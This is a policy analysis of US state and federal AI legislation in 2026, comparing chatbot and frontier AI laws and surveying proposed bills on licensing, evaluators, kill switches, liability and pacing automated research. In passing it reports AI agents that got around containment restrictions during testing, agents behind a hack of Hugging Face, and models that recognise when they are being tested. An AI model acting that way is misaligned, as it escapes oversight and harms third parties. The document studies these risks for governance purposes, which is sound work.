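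Chatbot bills then multiplied, from eight or nine in the Future of Privacy Forum's 2025 report to nearly 100 in its *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker*. The two counts may follow different rules, but that is unlikely to explain a tenfold rise. Frontier bills stayed scarce, and early in 2026 Botero and Zweifel-Keegan's *Five AI trends in the 2026 US state legislative session* found them in only six states: Illinois, Massachusetts, Michigan, Nebraska, Tennessee and Utah. By October only California, New York and Illinois had enacted frontier oversight laws, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

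Chatbot bills were not obviously easier to pass than frontier bills. Fewer than 14% of chatbot bills had become law by July. Botero and Zweifel-Keegan name eight frontier bills, and adding the Illinois bill that succeeded makes one law out of nine, or about 11%. Nine bills are too few for a reliable rate, and the list is probably incomplete. Still, the gap seems to have opened mainly because legislators wrote far more chatbot bills, not because they voted down frontier bills more often.

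These totals depend heavily on which bills each count excludes. The Future of Privacy Forum counted 210 bills for 2025, the National Conference of State Legislatures counted 589 that focus on the private sector, and other trackers list more than 1,000. Gluck and colleagues excluded changes to criminal law, so their chart probably omits many bills on sexual deepfakes and understates the number of consumer bills.

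Counts differ even for a narrow category of law. In September, *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) counted 12 states with companion chatbot laws, two from 2025 and ten from 2026. Two months earlier, Babwah Brennen had counted 14 from 2026, probably because he included "similar laws". Only three of the 12 laws were in force, in New York, California and Hawaii. The other nine take effect in 2027, which means that much of the lead in chatbot laws comes from laws not yet in force.

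### Mapping what the documents discuss

Counting laws gives a short disclosure law the same weight as a long statute with audits and penalties. Four recent projects examined the laws' content instead.

The MIT AI Risk Initiative worked with CSET, the Georgetown research centre, to classify governance documents by the risks they discuss. CSET's *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* (2026) announced an April update that brought the total above 1,000. The researchers used a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to read the documents. According to CSET, they chose it after comparing five models with six human reviewers on six documents. Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues then examined the federal documents in the collection more closely in *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (2026).

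*Most AI Governance Doesn't Govern* (Franklin, 2026) scored a much smaller, hand-picked set of prominent texts. *Global Index on Responsible AI 2026* (Adams, Adeleke and colleagues, 2026) sent questionnaires to researchers in 135 countries. The projects differ in ways that largely determine their results.

| Project | Material | What counts |
|---|---|---|
| MIT and CSET | More than 1,000 documents, mostly American and many only proposed | Any discussion of a risk, with a higher score for detailed measures |
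| Hung and colleagues | 684 federal documents from January 2020 to January 2026 | The same scale |
| Franklin | 21 laws, declarations and company policies, chosen partly for their relevance to frontier AI | 1 for a mention, 2 for provisions, 3 for provisions with enforcement |
| Adams and colleagues | National policies and laws from November 2023 to September 2025 | A policy on the subject and evidence that the government carries it out |

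The MIT results fit the idea that governments act late in a model's life. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Lifecycle Stages* reports that documents mention risks most often in connection with deployment and later operation, and tend to neglect risks specific to frontier AI. But the Initiative warns that the language model sometimes counts a document as covering a risk merely because the document uses governance vocabulary. The collection also contains little about countries outside the United States.

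Hung and colleagues found that 123 of the 684 federal documents discuss AI with dangerous capabilities, while only 38 discuss exposure to toxic content. Another 112 discuss cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm. Far fewer documents (38) discuss AI that pursues its own goals against human wishes, and ten of those describe detailed measures. Nine mention the risks from several AI systems interacting, one of them in detail.

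Federal officials and members of Congress have clearly considered severe risks but have imposed few duties to address them. In this dataset, a bill that never reached a vote counts the same as an enacted law, so the Hawley-Blumenthal proposal for inspecting models could raise the score for dangerous capabilities without binding any company.

### Two findings against a simple gap

Franklin compared his 21 instruments with 29 risks, which he grouped into eight domains. Alignment and control, the domain closest to the worries behind frontier rules, had the highest average score, 1.04 out of 3. Human and societal risks averaged 0.35 and economic risks 0.30. These results seem at first to contradict the claim that frontier safety lags behind.

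Companies' own policies raise that top score. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Google DeepMind's framework each scored 2.3 on alignment and control, compared with 1.3 for the EU's AI Act. Companies can rewrite these policies, as Anthropic did in February. In Franklin's terms, a score just above 1 also means the average document does little more than mention the subject.

The mean score across all 609 pairs of an instrument and a risk was 0.64. Of the 168 broader pairs of an instrument and a domain that Franklin also reports, only 2%, or about three, reached the top score, which is for provisions with enforcement. Nearly all of these came from the AI Act and the EU's Digital Services Act, a law on online platforms. Franklin published the scores in April, before the European Commission could enforce the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models and before Illinois passed its audit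 requirement, so a new scoring might find somewhat more enforcement.

Adams and colleagues conclude in the Global Index that governments treat AI safety as a technical problem and leave human harms under-governed. About 30 countries gained a policy on safety and security between the index's two editions, but only 49 of the 135 countries have one on misinformation and violence that AI makes easier, and 29 of those show evidence of carrying it out. Only 55 have policies on children's rights and AI.

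This disagreement is partly about definitions. Adams and colleagues define technical safety as systems being robust, reliable and secure. The index could therefore count a rule requiring hospitals to protect diagnostic software against hackers as progress on safety, although the rule does nothing about a developer testing an agent that can break into banks. Human harms also include things that consumer rules rarely cover. A chatbot law, for example, doesn't protect people from police use of AI. The researchers found credible evidence of governments using AI in unacceptably risky ways in 35 countries, and more than half of the cases involved mass biometric surveillance.

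The index also ends in September 2025, before the surge in chatbot laws, so it can't show whether consumer rules have since overtaken frontier rules. It does show that a government can neglect ordinary people and severe risks from frontier models at the same time.

### How one law can outweigh many

The unit of counting matters even more when a law covers several countries. In Europe, nine of the ten countries that newly gained safety coverage in the Global Index did so through the EU's AI Act. That act would count as one new law in a list of statutes, but it adds nine countries to the index's coverage. Both counts are correct, but neither measures how many developers have new duties.

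Idaho's companion chatbot law directly protects about 2 million of roughly 340 million Americans, or about 0.6%. A chatbot company might extend the same protections to everyone for convenience, but it could turn them on only for users in Idaho.

A developer can't easily limit the effects of a frontier law to the state that passed it. If it trains one model for the whole world, an Illinois audit of how it tests that model could also benefit people in Idaho and India. A fourth state that copied California's law would add another enforcer and more fines, but hardly any new safety work. There don't need to be as many frontier rules as chatbot rules, therefore. About ten developers matter most, and the laws of California and the EU already reach most of the Western ones.

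How demanding the few frontier laws are matters more than how many there are, and a count of fourteen laws against one doesn't measure that. A single strict frontier law could do more than a dozen weak ones, but the three American frontier laws mostly let developers choose their own standards, so they are not strict enough to make up for their small number.

Because there are so few frontier laws, a single court ruling could also leave a gap. If a court struck down California's law today, no state would require frontier developers to publish a safety framework until New York's law takes effect in January, whereas striking down one chatbot law would leave the others in force.

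### Bereaved parents and other visible victims

Chatbot bills multiplied between the 2025 and 2026 sessions, but frontier bills did not. The explanation that best fits this timing is that lawmakers had heard from victims' families. Miller (2025) reports in *US states narrowing AI regulatory efforts with chatbots in crosshairs* that by October 2025 grieving parents were suing AI companies in several states and telling their stories to lawmakers across the country. Psychiatrists were also reporting patients who had lost touch with reality after long conversations with chatbots. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum told Miller, correctly, that 2026 would be "the year of chatbots".

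California then named its chatbot law after a teenager who had died. The parents' testimony may have changed votes, since lawmakers heard their stories about chatbots while considering bills to regulate them. But chatbots were also becoming much more widely used, which could also explain the votes.

Frontier risks had no comparable victims when legislators drafted those bills. The Hugging Face hack became public only in July 2026, when most state sessions were over, so the 2027 sessions will be a better test of this explanation. If visible harm moves legislators, they should introduce more frontier bills, though perhaps not as many as after a child's death, since the hack's known victims were companies.

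Some legislators have tried to combine the two concerns. Frontier bills in Illinois, Nebraska, Tennessee and Utah also covered child protection, for example by requiring a published child safety plan. None of the four is among the three state frontier laws, so adding child protection was apparently not enough to get a frontier bill passed.

### Agreement between the parties, and among voters

Both Democratic and Republican states now pass chatbot laws, but all three frontier laws come from Democratic states. Of the states that enacted chatbot laws in 2026, six had governments wholly controlled by Democrats and eight by Republicans. The two states that enacted chatbot laws in 2025 were both Democratic.

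Agreement between the parties directly affects the count because it roughly doubles the number of states where a bill has a realistic chance. The parties don't necessarily write the bills together, though. Babwah Brennen found that 31% of the AI laws enacted in 2026 had sponsors from both parties, almost the same share as a year before. The parties also disagree about details, and Republicans are more likely to want strict age checks and parental supervision.

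Party disagreement is a weaker explanation for the shortage of frontier laws. Legislators introduced frontier bills in Republican-controlled Nebraska, Tennessee and Utah, and the Illinois House passed its bill unanimously. Republican voters and legislators may be less hostile to frontier rules than the Trump administration, which has consistently opposed such rules at the state level.

Polls don't show that the public wants chatbot rules but rejects frontier rules. In a Gallup survey from spring 2025, 80% of American adults wanted the government to maintain rules for AI safety and data security even if that slowed AI development. The Pew Research Center asked a question closer to consumer rules the same year, and 76% said it was extremely or very important to be able to tell whether AI or a person had made a picture, video or text.

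These surveys asked different questions, so the four-point difference between them isn't meaningful. Respondents may also have taken "rules for AI safety" to be about a chatbot, a self-driving car or a biological weapon. Support for both kinds of rule seems too broad for public opinion alone to explain the gap in lawmaking. People might care more about children's chatbots when they vote or call a legislator, but that is conjecture.

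### Agencies that already know the work

States have long protected consumers, so a new consumer rule usually has an obvious enforcer. An attorney general who already sues companies for misleading customers can also sue chatbot companies. Enforcing a frontier law requires people who can judge whether a test of a model's hacking skills was sound, and California was still building its AI oversight unit when its frontier law took effect.

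Botero and Zweifel-Keegan observe that state legislators generally use a consumer protection model for AI. The spread of narrow laws in 2026 fits that model. For instance, states enacted at least six laws restricting health insurers' use of AI, and they already supervise insurance.

The mappings offer some indirect support. Franklin thinks that coverage follows what institutions can already do, not the size of the risk. Hung and colleagues similarly find more attention to risks that fit existing legal categories, such as privacy and computer security, and less to harms that are technically complex, that build up slowly, or for which nobody is clearly responsible. But these are interpretations of a pattern, and neither project compared states with strong agencies to states with weak ones.

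One large exception, discrimination by algorithms, suggests that an existing agency isn't enough. States have civil rights offices and decades of discrimination law, yet Babwah Brennen describes a near total collapse in 2026 of broad protections against algorithmic discrimination. Colorado sharply cut back the leading law of this kind, which it had passed in 2024. Agencies probably make it easier to pass a rule that few powerful groups oppose.

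### What industry opposed, and what OpenAI supported

There is good evidence that industry opposition contributes to uneven AI lawmaking, but it concerns the difference between broad and narrow laws, not between consumer safety rules and frontier AI regulation. Gluck and colleagues report that businesses and free-market advocates fought broad AI laws in 2025, while narrow ones gained support from both parties. The governor of Virginia vetoed Democratic legislator Michelle Maldonado's bill on high-risk AI systems, calling it "burdensome". Maldonado told Miller that her next bill would be about chatbot transparency.

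Opposition can push legislators towards regulating chatbots, as it did with one legislator whose first bill covered decisions such as hiring. She replaced a broad consumer rule with a narrow one, and neither dealt with frontier models.

California's legislators weakened SB 53 after lobbying, but they also weakened both of the state's main chatbot bills. Lobbying therefore better explains why both kinds of law are mild than why one kind is so much more common.

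Campaign money might deter legislators from proposing a bill in the first place. In August 2025 investors and technology executives launched Leading the Future, a political fund with more than $100 million that opposes strict state regulation of AI. One of its first targets was Alex Bores, the New York legislator behind the RAISE Act. Anthropic later gave $20 million to a group on the other side. Seeing Bores targeted, a legislator elsewhere could easily have concluded that a frontier AI bill was not worth the trouble. That would help explain why so few exist, but unwritten bills leave no record, and there seems to be no study that measures the effect.

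Companies do not always try to block frontier rules. OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the Illinois law, including the audits, although OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, was at the same time one of the main backers of Leading the Future.

OpenAI may have supported the Illinois law for several reasons. The law adds little except audits to the duties OpenAI already has in California. A large developer can also afford an audit more easily than a smaller rival that is about to cross the revenue threshold. Or OpenAI's leaders may think audits are a good idea. The public record doesn't show which reason mattered, but the company's support suggests that leading developers will accept a frontier law if its demands are modest and similar from state to state.

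Other companies may be harder to satisfy. *CCIA Report Illustrates Expanding State Artificial Intelligence Regulation This Year* (Jones, 2026) presents the view of a trade association for communications and technology firms. The association objects to broad definitions, expansive liability and inconsistent requirements, and wants a national approach. These complaints apply to chatbot laws at least as much as to frontier laws, since there are more chatbot laws and they differ more.

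### The December 2025 order

Federal pressure on the states began before the chatbot surge. In 2025 Republican senators tried to add a moratorium on state AI laws to a budget bill, but the Senate rejected the moratorium. By November Republicans were circulating new language to stop states from enforcing their AI laws, according to *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (Quinlan, 2025).

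The next month, Trump signed an executive order that created a task force in the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws that were not "minimally burdensome". It also told the Commerce Department to explore withholding federal broadband money from states with "onerous" AI laws. The order listed subjects on which the federal government should not override the states, including child safety and data centres.

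A legislator who wanted to act on AI without provoking the federal government therefore had a reason to choose children's chatbots. The results are consistent with this. States passed many laws on both of the listed subjects in 2026, and only 29 had enacted any AI law by July, down from 39 a year earlier.

There is also evidence against this. Miller reported the turn towards chatbots in October 2025, two months before the order, so the order can't have started it. If the threat to broadband money had worked, states with more to lose should have held back. By July, states without a new AI law did have more of this funding on average ($921 million) than states with one ($742 million). But California has since enacted its laws, and Babwah Brennen calculates that moving it alone into the other group would reverse the difference, to $780 million for states without a new law and $874 million for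 states with one.

The Associated Press's *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) reported in June that states were increasingly regulating AI despite the president's warning. The president's order probably reinforced a choice many legislators were already making. Babwah Brennen likewise says only that federal efforts may have influenced which subjects the laws covered.

### A bill that would hit frontier laws hardest

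Congress could do far more than the president to change the balance. Zhang and colleagues note that state AI laws generally stand unless Congress passes a law overriding them. The privacy group EPIC takes the same position and has contested every federal attempt at preemption since the December order, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

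In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft bill that would override state laws for three years. GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026) describes the target as laws on AI development. That description fits the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois much better than rules about what chatbots tell children.

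States might have gained something in return for losing these laws, because the draft would also have required audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind twice a year, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). Illinois requires audits once a year. House Democrats rejected the draft within hours, and a safety group argued that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

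Even a federal draft that never becomes law might discourage states from regulating frontier AI. A legislator may not want to spend a session on a complicated frontier bill that Congress could override a year later, especially when a chatbot bill is easier to explain and less likely to be overridden. Nobody appears to have asked legislators whether they think this way.

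## Which safety measures are still missing?

Congress could also add to the frontier rules instead of overriding them. Several members want to give the federal government powers that no government fully has yet, such as placing its own testers inside AI companies or limiting how fast models improve.

The table shows the status of eight such measures in early December 2026. "In part" means a binding rule exists but covers only part of the measure or leaves the details to companies.

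| Measure | EU | US states | China | South Korea |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval before release | No, but the Commission can restrict a model in urgent cases | No | In part: a filing for public services, mostly about content | No |
| Safety standard set by the government | In part: the Commission can reject a company's view of acceptable risk | No | In part: pass marks for content | No, only a duty to manage risks |
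| Evaluators stationed inside companies | No, but officials can demand access to a model | No, but Illinois requires yearly audits from 2028 | No | No |
| Power to halt training | Unclear | No express power | No express power | No express power, but the ministry can order corrections |
| Limits on automated AI research or capability growth | No | No | No | No |
| Security standard for model weights | In part: a binding duty, with a minimum level only in the voluntary code | In part: companies must follow their own plans | Only general cybersecurity law | Only the general duty to manage risks |
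| Liability for what a model does unprompted | In part: product liability towards individuals | In part: California rules out one defence | Only general law | Only general law |
| International agreement to limit development | No | Outside their powers | No | No |

Britain, Japan and the US federal government have no frontier AI law that requires any of these measures, although the US government asks developers for voluntary tests and audits.

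### The bills in Congress

The bills now in Congress grew partly out of the Great American AI Act, the draft Obernolte and Trahan released in June. According to LawAI, a legal research organisation, Obernolte had spent months looking for a Democrat who would support overriding state AI laws. Trahan wrote that the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model had motivated her to join him.

The draft bill would have required developers with more than $500 million in revenue to publish a safety framework, report accidents to CAISI, and undergo audits by organisations that CAISI licensed, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. It would have addressed the security of model weights only by commissioning studies, according to American Action Forum's *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act*. Democrats and some conservatives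 opposed preemption, including Chip Roy, a Republican from Texas, who called it a "non-starter".

Seven weeks later, three Republicans and three Democrats introduced the frontier part as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists the bill as pending in committee. According to Restrepo's *The FRONTIER Act Explained* (2026), it covers models above 10^26 FLOP and would require the largest developers to hire licensed verifiers.

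The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) also describes a strong emergency power in the July bill. The commerce secretary could issue an order against a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, but would have to justify it at a quick hearing if the developer objected. Each violation would cost up to $10 million per day. No federal official could restrict a model on those grounds in any other way, so the Commerce Department might no longer be able to send a letter like the one it sent Anthropic in June. The bill would also prevent states from adding new duties on catastrophic risk.

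Trahan has since revised the bill, and two more proposals appeared in early December. The comparison below draws on *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) and on press releases that Targeted News Service carried about the SAFE draft and the MONITOR Act.

| | SAFE AI Act | MONITOR Act | Revised FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Representatives Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer (Democrats) and Celeste Maloy (Republican) | Senator Adam Schiff (Democrat) | Trahan; Obernolte has not joined |
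| Status | Discussion draft of 2 December | Schiff announced its introduction on 3 December | Revision of the July bill |
| Who tests the models | Government evaluators inside the companies | Independent verifiers | Independent verifiers |
| Main requirement | Models must meet federal standards before internal or external use | The developer needs approval before release | Outside verification, without binding federal safety standards |
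| Stronger state laws | Stay in force | Stay in force | Stay in force |

All three proposals would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Rep. Sara Jacobs called the SAFE proposal "a floor – not a ceiling" for the states (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Six months earlier, Obernolte and Trahan had offered federal rules in exchange for a freeze on state rules.

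None of these bills is close to becoming law. Unfinished bills lapse when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, so their sponsors will have to reintroduce them in the next one, which Democrats will control. The bills would then need President Trump's signature or a two-thirds majority in both houses to override his veto. In September Trump called warnings about AI a "hoax" and wrote that the only guardrail it needs is a strong and smart president, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026).

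The SAFE draft would also take effect slowly. Most of its provisions would start after 18 months, so if Trump signed it on 1 March 2027, they would apply from September 2028. OpenAI hopes to have a true automated AI researcher by about March 2028, six months earlier. Only the commerce secretary's emergency power would start almost immediately.

### Approval before release

China already makes companies wait for official review, but its reviewers mostly check what a chatbot tells its users. The MONITOR Act would make release depend on how dangerous a model is. Hashim and colleagues are only partly right that it would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does. Officials delayed the full launch of GPT-5.6, but the White House denied that OpenAI needed permission. A licence would at least give OpenAI a formal decision that it could challenge in court.

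The main difficulty is deciding which tests a model has to pass. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), which comments on a blueprint for federal rules, warns that the blueprint's severe-risk evaluations and third-party audits rely on methods that don't exist yet. A licensing office could approve models on weak evidence, giving them an unearned official endorsement, or hold them back until the tests improve, which might amount to a moratorium. Cyber capability is particularly awkward because a hospital can use the same skills to find a flaw before an attack that a criminal would use to break in.

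A narrower option is to allow the release of models by default and block only the most dangerous. Anthropic circulated a draft bill that takes this approach in October. A judge in Washington could block a model only if it posed an imminent threat of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or severely injuring more than 50 people, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* (2026).

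Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, argues that this draft is much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and might make it legally harder than it is today to stop a dangerous release. He has a point, since the Commerce Department needed only a letter to restrict two of Anthropic's models in June. The word "imminent" is also a problem for models with published weights, because criminals might need months to turn a downloaded model into a weapon, and by then no judge could recall it. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reports that Anthropic said it would revise the draft after safety advocates objected.

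### A standard that companies can't rewrite

Neither the AI Act nor the state laws set a limit in advance on how dangerous a model may be. The SAFE draft would have the federal government set standards that a model must meet before anyone uses it, including the developer's own staff. California may move in the same direction. On 18 November the state published recommendations for its own baseline standards, according to Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers*.

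The lack of agreed tests is as much a problem for this measure as for licensing, and models that recognise when they are being tested make the problem worse. But a standard can also cover a company's precautions, such as how it contains agents during tests, and officials can check those precautions more easily than a model's capabilities. After the Hugging Face hack, Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a sponsor of the July FRONTIER Act, pushed to add containment language to it (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*). Containment seems the best place to begin, because the incidents of 2026 have shown what goes wrong.

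Senators have discussed a duty of care, which would be more flexible. Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) reports, citing a Senate aide and a lobbyist, that negotiators might let the commerce secretary demand proof that developers were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. A company couldn't satisfy such a duty just by following its own framework. The secretary could ask why it restarted the tests after its agents had got around two sets of restrictions, as OpenAI's had by the summer.

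Under a duty of care, nobody knows in advance what counts as reasonable, a complaint that also applied to California's SB 1047. Senate talks have also been slow. *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported on 10 September that senators might introduce a safety bill the following week. Five days later, Senate Majority Leader John Thune was still working on an AI bill with Democrat Amy Klobuchar and doubted it would gain traction. No duty-of-care text appears to have come out of the Senate by early December.

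### Evaluators inside companies

An evaluator who works inside a company can see things a yearly auditor would miss, such as the early warning signs at OpenAI. Under the SAFE draft, these evaluators would work for the government and test models before internal use and before release. It is less clear whether they would have to examine agents still in training, like those behind most of the Hugging Face hack. That may depend on how the final text defines internal use.

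In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, Schiff (2026) called independent monitors inside AI companies one of the most promising suggestions, although the MONITOR Act relies on outside verification organisations. California lawmakers also want to place independent auditors inside the companies that build the most advanced models, according to PYMNTS's *California Bill Would Put Safety Auditors Inside AI Labs* (2026).

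Companies have good reason to worry that a permanent evaluator would learn about unreleased products and training methods worth billions of dollars, and might later take a job with a rival. Barring evaluators from joining rivals for a year or two would help, but it would also deter some of the few people who can do the work.

Staffing may be the harder constraint. Placing ten evaluators at each of the six companies that signed the White House accord would take 60 people, far more than the EU's evaluation unit had in August. Independent verifiers would share the work, and the July FRONTIER Act included licensing to keep them honest. According to Fathom, a group that supports the bill, the government could revoke a verifier's licence if its work didn't hold up in practice. However, that remedy comes only after a verifier has missed something.

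### Stopping a training run

No frontier AI law clearly lets an official halt training. In the EU, the Commission might argue that its power to request that a company reduce systemic risk includes stopping a training run, but the company could invoke the AI Act's research exemption.

Two American proposals would let the government stop AI models in an emergency. Jacobs says the SAFE proposal would cover models that pose "a serious and immediate danger". Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran introduced the other, the AI Kill Switch Act, in July. It would require developers to maintain the technical ability to throttle, suspend or shut down their most powerful systems (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH*, 2026). The Department of Homeland Security could order a shutdown in certain emergencies (Roll Call, *AI companies would need ‘kill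 switch’ under new bipartisan bill*, 2026).

A shutdown switch is useful only if someone knows when to use it. Bureau of AI points out that emergency proposals assume someone can recognise an imminent catastrophe, and asks what evidence would justify a shutdown and whether anyone has tested the procedure. Recognising the danger is harder during training, because a developer may not know what a model can do until the run is well advanced. Officials would probably need tests at fixed points during training, which the EU's code already calls for from its signatories, and a rule about which results mean training should stop.

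Halting a run is also expensive. If 100,000 chips stood idle and each would otherwise earn $2 an hour, the company would lose about $4.8 million a day, or $144 million a month. It could reduce that loss by using the chips to serve customers. A penalty of $10 million a day, as in the July FRONTIER Act, would exceed the cost of idle chips, but perhaps not the value of beating a rival to the next model.

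### Slowing down

The greatest gap concerns the speed of AI progress. None of the EU, US state, Chinese or South Korean rules limits how much AI research a company may automate or how quickly its models may improve. The forecasts of future risk tiers in the EU's code come closest to doing so.

A model could help build a stronger successor, which would help build the next one even faster, until people could no longer check the work properly. Hashim and colleagues describe the SAFE draft as the first bill to directly address this risk, often called recursive self-improvement. Under the draft, CAISI could make companies set and obey "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" or on what goes into developing a model. It could also require a certain level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues think this power would in effect let CAISI ban fully automated AI research.

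Some people in the AI industry have called for slower development. *Pacing the Frontier*, a July 2026 open letter from more than 1,100 employees of AI companies, asked the US government to support international work on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown, and Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk backed the call.

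In November Amodei published a plan for legislation, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He opposes a general pause but wants mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside companies, and a government power to block risky training. Companies would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Researchers could keep using the older model in the meantime, so the wait would slow research without stopping it. The wait would be useful mainly if evaluators used the time to look for sabotage or deception.

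Anthropic has begun a weaker version on its own. It will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research, and it has delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days.

David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026). The term usually means that an industry has shaped regulation to suit itself, for instance by pushing for paperwork that only large companies can afford. Requiring evaluators and risk assessments could have that effect if the law covered small developers. The accusation fits the waiting period poorly, because waiting would most hurt the company with the strongest model, which in November was arguably Anthropic. It fits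 Anthropic's October draft better, because that draft would have narrowed the government's power to block the company's own products.

A bill in California goes further than either Amodei or the SAFE draft. Senator Josh Becker introduced SB 27, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, on 7 December. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing SB 27*, support the bill and advised one of its co-sponsors. They explain that it would apply to developers that spend more than $1 billion a year on frontier research and have trained a model with more than 10^25 FLOP. From 1 April 2027, the bill would impose two limits:

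- **A cap on research computing.** Only a set share of the company's computing power could go to frontier research and development, including training, experiments and AI agents that do research.
- **A delay on internal use.** For a set time after a model's weights last changed, the company could train, test and sell the model or use it for safety and security, but couldn't use it to automate frontier research.

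The cap is proportional, so a company that doubled its total computing power could also double its research. This makes the cap a fairly weak limit while companies are building data centres quickly. The delay might be much stricter than it looks. If a company fine-tuned an internal model every day, the delay would restart every day, and the company could not use that model for research until it stopped changing it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *RTFB*, adds that officials might later be able to impose absolute limits on how capable models become. He endorses the bill because he thinks the situation is urgent, but says he would not have done so a year ago.

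Any speed limit on AI development would face at least two practical problems. First, there is no agreed unit for capability, and a benchmark score that jumps by ten points may reflect a better test setup rather than a more dangerous model. Limits on computing power are easier to measure, but they miss progress from better algorithms. Second, inspectors would have to distinguish research that makes models stronger from research that makes them safer, even though the same engineer may do both in one afternoon with the same agents.

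The political objection is competition with China. House Speaker Mike Johnson said in September that the United States can't have a moratorium because "we will lose our edge to China". If a Chinese developer were six months behind and didn't slow down, a three-month delay for American companies would halve their lead. But the argument is weaker against a short delay than against a moratorium, and it assumes that the lead matters more than the chance to find a serious fault. It is also weak against rules on containment or weight security, which would slow companies much less.

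### Protecting the weights

A lead over China matters little if someone can copy the model. The EU's voluntary code is the only rule in the table that specifies how strong an attacker a company must be able to resist. Like the state laws, the July FRONTIER Act relied on developers' frameworks, but a new Commerce official would have set minimum requirements for those frameworks.

Security is easier to test than the other measures, since security firms already know how to attack a company's systems and report what they could reach. The main obstacle is that strong security slows down work. Keeping out a foreign intelligence service may require isolated networks, background checks and fewer researchers with access to the weights. A government would also have to keep some requirements secret so that thieves couldn't study them. Still, a binding minimum level of security would be easier to write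 than a limit on capabilities, and it should appeal to politicians who worry more about China than about rogue AI.

According to Mowshowitz, SB 27 would require companies to spend a minimum amount on safety and security. Inspectors could easily check compliance, but a company can spend a great deal on security and still leave a vulnerability.

### Paying for what a model does by itself

If a company's agent breaks into someone else's systems without instructions, the victim usually has to prove negligence, even in California. From 9 December 2026, EU countries must apply new product liability rules that cover software and don't require proof of negligence. These rules protect only individuals, so a company like Hugging Face couldn't use them. They also cover only products on the market or in service, not experiments.

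The SAFE draft would hold developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. A victim in Hugging Face's position could then probably claim its costs without having to show what OpenAI's staff knew and when. Developers would have a financial reason to prevent such incidents even where no rule covered them, which makes liability attractive when officials don't know which precautions work.

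It would be hard to decide which actions count as unprompted. A customer might ask an agent to reduce the company's hosting bill, and the agent might do so by taking over another firm's servers, which the customer never asked for. A developer that publishes weights would face a further difficulty, because someone else may have retrained the model before it did any damage. Liability also can't fully cover the worst cases, since damages for a catastrophe could exceed everything the developer owns.

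### An agreement between countries

No binding international agreement limits the development of frontier models. The Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI concerns human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and the promises developers made in Seoul were voluntary. Belfield has proposed AI counterparts to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, and to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

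Inspectors could look for large training runs because these need huge numbers of chips and a lot of electricity. Checking whether a company was using agents to automate its research would be much harder, since the same data centre can serve customers and run experiments. Each country would also have to risk exposing some of its most valuable secrets to foreigners.

The American and Chinese governments may not need to agree on much at first. Chinese officials have published warnings about much the same AI misbehaviour that American companies reported in 2026. The two governments could exchange reports of these incidents without revealing how either side trains its models. This would not slow AI development, but it would help each government learn whether it can trust the other's reports before they try to negotiate a limit.

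## Should the law govern the model or only its uses?

Most of the missing measures would apply to a model or its developer, however people later used the product. Some critics think the law should regulate only the uses of models. Others would start with the model, the company that builds it, or the people AI is already hurting.

### Regulate the uses

The computer scientist and investor Andrew Ng argued for regulating uses of AI rather than models in TIME in 2024, when he opposed California's SB 1047. He compared AI to an electric motor, which can end up in a blender, a dialysis machine or a guided bomb. The motor's maker can't guarantee that nobody will build a bomb with it, so Ng would regulate the blender rather than the motor. In a statement to the US Senate, Ng said that once we consider a specific application, such as a medical device, we can work out which outcomes we want and regulate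 accordingly.

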